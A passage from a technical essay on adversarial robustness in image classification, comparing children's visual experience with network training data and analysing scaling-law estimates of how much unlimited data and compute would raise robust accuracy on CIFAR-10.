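Children and networks also differ in how their images are distributed across categories. The record network had about 30 million generated images of each class. At 63 million fixations a year, a child would have to look only at frogs for almost six months to match that for one class. Children therefore learn from far fewer examples per category. But the ImageNet experiments suggest that images of other objects also help, so the total may matter more than the count per category.

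In 2023, Huber and co-authors compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and networks at recognising photographs with ordinary distortions, and estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives. Children aged four to six already did better than networks trained on ImageNet, and by that estimate they had needed relatively little data. The networks that matched people had trained on far larger datasets. The result may not carry over to adversarial perturbations, because ordinary distortions are not chosen to fool the viewer, and larger ordinary datasets are known to make networks more robust to such distortions.

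### Why the two counts are not alike

Nearly every image in a standard training set has a label, while a child rarely hears the name of the thing it is looking at. This difference probably matters less than it seems. When Carmon and colleagues hid the labels of their additional SVHN images, robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. However, their method needs a reasonably accurate classifier to begin with, which a child would also have to acquire.

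A child also sees images in sequence. As the child moves around a frog, or the frog jumps, the shape, shading and background change while the object stays the same. A learner can use that continuity to work out which changes to ignore, without labels. A collection of unrelated photographs cannot provide this information, however large it is. Veerabadran and colleagues list the richness of natural experience first among the reasons people resist perturbations better than networks do. They cite evidence that networks become more robust with larger training sets, which fits the data-scarcity explanation, but they find those sets lacking in variety of experience as much as in size.

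Their other reasons have little to do with the number of images. People use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and networks trained on several tasks at once have proved harder to attack on each. People represent depth and separate objects from their surroundings, which most classifiers do at best implicitly. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, whereas information in most classifiers flows only forwards. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that this feedback explains why longer viewing protects people. They also noted that people might still be vulnerable when they have more time, but not to attacks computed on feedforward networks.

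A count of fixations also leaves out evolution. Natural selection shaped the structure of a newborn's visual system over many earlier generations. That inherited structure could work like the fixed first layer in Schmidt and colleagues' MNIST network, which reduced the number of training images needed. Their lower bound on sample size also assumes randomly drawn classes, an assumption that doesn't hold for an animal whose ancestors survived in the same visual world.

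The most telling difference is that children learn from images nobody has deliberately altered. CLIP is therefore a closer counterpart to a child than the CIFAR-10 record holder is. It learned from 400 million ordinary web images and still fails almost completely under AutoAttack. The difference between CLIP and people is partly due to the stronger test, since the attack on CLIP used the model's own gradients. But Veerabadran and colleagues tested both a network and people on perturbations computed for other systems, and these swayed the network on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people.

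A five-year-old is plainly harder to fool than CLIP, but the two should be about equally hard to fool if the number of ordinary images decided robustness. This is further evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable merely because they have trained on too few ordinary images. It also shows that a learner can become robust to such perturbations without an adversary, which no network has done on photographs at the usual budgets. Gaziv and colleagues find that adversarial training yields a better model of adult vision, but they leave open whether people acquire their robustness in a similar way.

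We can conclude much less from the human example about adversarially trained networks. Humans recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the 17-point gap between the record and the human estimate is not an unavoidable result of the images themselves. Humans' advantage could come from the kind of data they receive, inherited structure or the way they learn, any of which would let them learn more from a given number of images. More images might still help a network that has none of these advantages. Training networks on footage from cameras worn by young children could begin to separate the causes. If such a network resisted attacks much better than one trained on the same number of unrelated photographs, the kind of data would matter more than the amount. If it did no better, inherited structure and the learning method would become the likelier explanations.

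## Estimates of what unlimited data would add

The gain from extra images shrinks as the training set grows, so no experiment can directly measure what unlimited data would achieve. Researchers can only fit a curve to feasible training runs and extend it. Bartoldson and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10 and estimated, with their main formula, that unlimited images of perfect quality would raise the record network's robust accuracy from about 74% to about 85%. That would close roughly 70% of the gap to a ceiling near 90%. It is less clear how much of that gain is due to fixing a shortage of data.

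### The training runs

The fit is based on eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained them on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million generated images, in seven versions of different quality. Three of the versions had only 30 million images. Most of the poorer versions came from running the same diffusion model, EDM, for fewer steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and twenty steps gave 1.82. The best version, with an FID of 1.65, came from a different sampling method. The project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

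Each network saw almost every image only once, as in scaling studies of language models. Runs with more images therefore also had more training, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The previous record holder, a network by Wang and colleagues, had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy. All the fits implied that it was too large for the number of images it had processed in training. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, which let them process more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy.

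The 73.71% record came from a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples. These included repeats, since there were only 300 million generated images. One sample in eight was a real photograph, so each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs appeared about 1,250 times. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no photographs, reached 71.7%.

### The fitted formula

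The main formula splits the test loss into a part that depends on the number of parameters N, a part that depends on the number of images D, and a part that neither can remove:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B'}{D^{0.23}}+E'$$

$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. Perfect images have an FID of 0, so B′ equals B and E′ equals E. At an FID of 1.65, B′ falls to 7.53 and E′ rises to 0.561. Poorer images therefore raise the loss that remains even with unlimited data. They also make the middle term smaller, because adding more of them helps less.

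The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked test images. Bartoldson and colleagues converted it into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks, which matched the measured accuracies closely (R² = 0.98):

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

A reduction of 0.01 in the loss is therefore worth 0.75 points of accuracy.

They first fitted A, B, E and the two main exponents to the runs on the best images, then held these constant and fitted the two quality exponents to three other versions of the data. The formula also predicted the losses on two versions they had not used for fitting. They dropped runs in which a network with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted in those runs. This left 28 of the 40 runs on the best images. Putting the dropped runs back changed the constants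 only slightly.

### Splitting up the shortfall

The paper does not report how much each term contributes to the record network's error. The breakdown below is a separate calculation that uses the published constants, with N = 366 million, D = 500 million and an FID of 1.65, and removes one limit at a time.

| Setting | Loss | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network | 0.695 | 73.6% | – |
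| Unlimited images of the same quality | 0.620 | 79.3% | 5.6 points |
| Unlimited images of perfect quality | 0.539 | 85.4% | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited network size as well | 0.480 | 89.8% | 4.4 points |

The record network falls about 26 points short of 100%. Of these, the number of images accounts for about 6 points, their quality for another 6, and the network's size for 4. The other 10 would remain even with unlimited resources.

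Quantity and quality together account for 11.7 points, which is 44% of the gap to 100%, but 73% of the gap to the formula's limit of 89.8% and 70% of the gap to the human ceiling. Quantity alone accounts for only about a third of the gap to either of these lower ceilings.

The split between quantity and quality depends on which is improved first. If the images become perfect while their number stays at 500 million, quality adds 4.3 points and quantity then adds 7.4. The total gain and the contribution of network size stay the same. Extra images help more when image quality is higher, so part of the gain depends on having both.

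The gain from more images would also come slowly. Ten times as many images of the same quality would add 2.3 points, and another tenfold increase would add only 1.4. Getting half of the 5.6 points would take about 20 times as many images, or 10 billion.

Parameters and training images can partly replace each other. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss by training on a little over twice as many images, which takes about 10% more computation.

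### Testing the estimate

#### A second formula

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula in which poor image quality directly limits the benefit of quantity:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

As D grows, B/D shrinks towards zero but the quality term stays, so beyond some number of images, adding more of the same quality hardly helps. This second formula fits all seven versions of the data at once, whereas the first fits poorly when the worst version is included. The second formula's constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, Q = 0.007, β = 0.22 and κ = 0.6, and E′ = 0.52 + 0.04 log(1 + FID).

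The same arithmetic as before gives this comparison. The ranges cover both orders of removing the limits.

| Source of error | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of images | 5.6 to 7.4 points | 1.7 to 6.4 points |
| Quality of images | 4.3 to 6.1 points | 3.4 to 8.1 points |
| Quantity and quality together | 11.7 points | 9.8 points |
| Network size | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
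| Error that remains | 10.2 points | 13.2 points |

With unlimited data and network size, the second formula gives 86.8%, about three points lower than the first. Data still accounts for 71% of the shortfall from that limit, so its overall share is stable, but the part due to quantity is smaller. With today's generators, unlimited images would add 1.7 points instead of the first formula's 5.6, and ten times as many images would add 1.4 instead of 2.3.

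One argument for the formulas is that the first limit is close to the human ceiling. The second limit is almost four points below that ceiling, so it also weakens this argument.

#### More images or more training

Because each image appears only once, the formulas cannot separate the effect of more images from the effect of more training. Wang and colleagues' longer runs allow a rough check. With a fixed pool of 20 million generated images, their small network gained 3.5 points when they extended training from 20 million to 80 million samples. The first formula gives a gain of 3.2 points when the number of new images increases over the same range.

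At that scale, repeated images seem to help about as much as new ones. This agrees with the sandwich argument, because a network that has barely repeated its generated images has almost no gap left for more data to close. So some of the 5.6 points attributed to quantity would probably come from training longer on the existing 300 million images, though how much is unknown for a network of the record holder's size.

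The repeats in the record run add a smaller uncertainty. Setting D to 300 million, the number of distinct generated images, rather than 500 million lowers the first formula's estimate from 73.6% to 72.9%. Most of the fitted runs contained few repeats, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that occasional repetition made no notable difference.

#### Whether poor images count as a shortage

The quality term is the other half of the data's share, and whether it counts as scarcity is debatable. A defender of the data-scarcity explanation can argue that the generator is imperfect because it learned from only 50,000 photographs, so better images would require more photographs.

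Wang and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, support this. They added one million generated images to the training set, using one of two generators. Robust accuracy was 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's own photographs and 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. An earlier network trained without generated images reached 21.56%. The second generator's extra photographs seem to have added almost eight points, although the share of generated images in training also differed and the second generator may have seen some of the test photographs.

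But image quality can improve without any new photographs. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wang and colleagues used the same diffusion model to make one million images with either 5 or 20 steps. The extra steps, which required only more computation, lowered the FID from 35.54 to 1.82 and raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%. A better generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs may likewise provide some of the remaining six points.

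The FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful generated images are for training. Wang and colleagues computed it by comparing generated images with the original training photographs, so a generator that copied those photographs would score close to 0 and add nothing new. The formulas treat an FID of 0 as equivalent to an endless supply of new CIFAR-10 photographs. No run used images with an FID below 1.65, so the estimated effect of lowering the FID from 1.65 to 0 is extrapolated from poorer images.

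#### Accuracy measure and architecture

The fitted accuracies are for 40 steps of PGD, but the record network's 73.71% is an AutoAttack score. Its PGD accuracy should be near 74.7%, so the first formula underestimates it by about a point. The photographs mixed into its training data may explain the difference, since the fitted runs used none. Under AutoAttack, the limit would be closer to 89% than to 90%. The gains in the breakdown hardly change, because a constant offset between the two attacks cancels out when accuracies are subtracted.

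A larger problem is that all the networks are wide residual networks trained with the same loss function. The constant E is therefore the loss that remains for this family of networks trained this way, and another design could have a lower E. Architecture does make some difference, since a modified residual network had already raised the earlier record from 70.69% to 71.07%. That improvement is not evidence about the limit, however, because it could come from any of the three terms.

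#### Extrapolation

The limit near 90% lies far outside the measured range. The first formula gives a loss of about 0.70 for the record network and 0.48 at the limit. The line that converts loss to accuracy cannot hold at every loss, because it would give more than 100% accuracy for any loss below 0.34.

The existence of a limit also partly follows from the choice of formula. In a third method, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a power law with no constant term to the lowest loss achieved at each level of computation, so the predicted loss keeps falling towards zero. The three methods fit the existing runs similarly well but disagree further out. For 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation of the record run, and images with an FID of 1.76, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The line converts these to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%, a disagreement of up to nine or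 ten points well short of the limit.

### The cost of reaching human level

Adversarial training of these networks takes about 7,822 operations per parameter for each image, while training a language model takes about six per parameter for each word fragment. The difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because each adversarial training step takes nine times as many operations as an ordinary one. At that rate, the record run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Training the language model Llama-7B took 4 × 10²² by the usual rule of thumb.

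Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, training a model to match human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is about 700 million times as much computation as the record run used. Under the first formula, the optimal way to use it would be to train a network with 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images.

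The formula gives 88.7% for that network, which is below the human estimate. With the published constants, the limit is 89.8%, so no amount of computation reaches 90.46%. The figure of 10³⁰ is best understood as the rough scale at which the curve has almost flattened.

These estimates assume perfect images. With images at an FID of 1.65, robust accuracy would level off at 83.7% under the first formula and 78.7% under the second, even with unlimited images and an unlimited network. At that point, more computation would help this type of network only if it had better generators or new photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

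### Other scaling laws

#### More computation on the same images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already asked how far computation alone could go. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used one million generated images. They then took the best AutoAttack result at each level of computation and fitted

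$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

with accuracy in per cent and an R² of 0.76. Ten times more computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would turn 60% into 61.4%. At this rate, going from their best result of 60.14% to 90% would take between 10¹² and 10³⁵ times more computation. The range is so wide because the published exponent has only one significant digit.

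In Bartoldson and colleagues' first formula, by contrast, a tenfold increase in computation adds about 2.4 points to the record network if it is split optimally between parameters and images. The most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier networks never had more than about a million images, so extra computation could go to larger networks, stronger attacks or more repetition, but not to new data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that networks with generated images improved considerably faster with computation than networks without them. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

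They also tried to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings. The most useful predictors were the use of generated images, the loss function and the number of parameters. For networks trained with generated images, the loss function mattered much less and the number of parameters mattered more.

Their least expected result was that they could not reproduce the 63.58% scored by a network from Gowal and colleagues. They copied its settings and checked their code carefully but got only 59.92%. The gap of 3.7 points is larger than the gain that either formula gives for a tenfold increase in data, so differences in implementation can hide the effect of data when researchers compare networks from different groups. The fits of Bartoldson and colleagues largely avoid this problem because all their runs come from one team and one recipe.

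#### Certified robustness

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effect of data from that of computation. When they trained on a fraction of CIFAR-10, they ran proportionally more epochs, so every network received the same amount of training. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. To make such proofs possible, they built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does.

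Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, or about 17 per tenfold increase, up to the full 50,000 images. Training longer on a fixed number of images helped much less, and that gain leveled off. The networks could also fit the training set robustly, so network size was not the limit at this scale. These results are stronger evidence of a real shortage of photographs than the scaling fits are, because extra training cannot explain the gains from adding images.

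Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracy curves looked like parts of a single S-shape that is flat near chance, rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of images and flattens as it approaches 100%. When Prach and Lampert added up to a million of Wang and colleagues' generated images, accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank unless the networks grew too. Another group's larger and more carefully trained network reached 78.1% with a million generated images.

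These results don't suggest a ceiling near 90%, but the attack budget was much smaller. The attacker could change an image by an ℓ2 length of at most 36/255, or 0.14. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times as much. A change of 0.14 should almost never alter what a person sees, so few images should become invalid and keep accuracy below 100%. The ceiling near 90% is probably specific to the 8/255 budget.

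Prach and Lampert also suggested that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of training images because classifiers do better on test images that are closer to a training image. They estimated that the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as if CIFAR-10 images varied in about 28 independent ways, so halving it would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need about 10³¹ images to become very robust.

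They proved that unlimited data would in principle make the nearest-image method robust, provided that a robust classifier exists. If some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ, the nearest-image method withstands perturbations of size δ/2 on at least 99% of test images, given at least 37⌈1/δ⌉^d training images, where d is the number of values per image. For perturbations of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this bound is about 10³⁷⁰⁰ images. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the theorem's condition at this budget, since some attacked images no longer show their original class, so the theorem doesn't contradict a limit below 100%.

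Their lower bound is just as extreme. On data they constructed, any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% on average unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, although an ordinary classifier is easy to learn. One tiny value in each example reveals its class, but an attacker can erase it. The other values also determine the class, but only through an arbitrary rule that a learner has to memorise case by case, and the number of cases doubles with each additional dimension.

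Photographs follow much more regular rules, but CIFAR-10 contains some such fragile information. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the rest classified 85% of test images correctly, while a certified one did no better than chance. A robust network cannot use that information, so it has to learn from patterns that generalise less easily, which takes more examples.

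#### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises the two CIFAR-10 studies as showing that scale alone is not a full solution, at least for images. It also cautions that many attacks succeed more often with more computation, so a test with a fixed attack gives only limited information about what happens when attackers and defenders both scale up. This caution applies to both studies because AutoAttack and 40-step PGD use a fixed amount of computation, and the fitted limits hold only for attacks of that strength.

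### Nothing comparable for ImageNet

There seems to be no equivalent formula for adversarial training on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues thought that repeating even their simpler study on ImageNet would take an impractical amount of computation. One of their larger networks needed more than 16 days on CIFAR-10, using a machine with four graphics processors. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing their findings with vision transformers on ImageNet, but did not do so.

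The formulas of Zimmerli and colleagues come closest to estimating what unlimited data would add, but they concern visible changes to images and have no term for an error that remains with unlimited data.

The adversarially trained transformers of 2024 provide a few measurements of how robustness changes with the amount of data. The ViT-H gained about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in images, nearly twice the 2.3 points that the first CIFAR-10 formula gives for the record network. But the transformer runs differed in more than the number of images, so a curve fitted to them could not isolate the effect of data or locate a ceiling. There is also no estimate of the human ceiling for ImageNet at 4/255, so we don't know how much of the robustness deficit on ImageNet is due to data.
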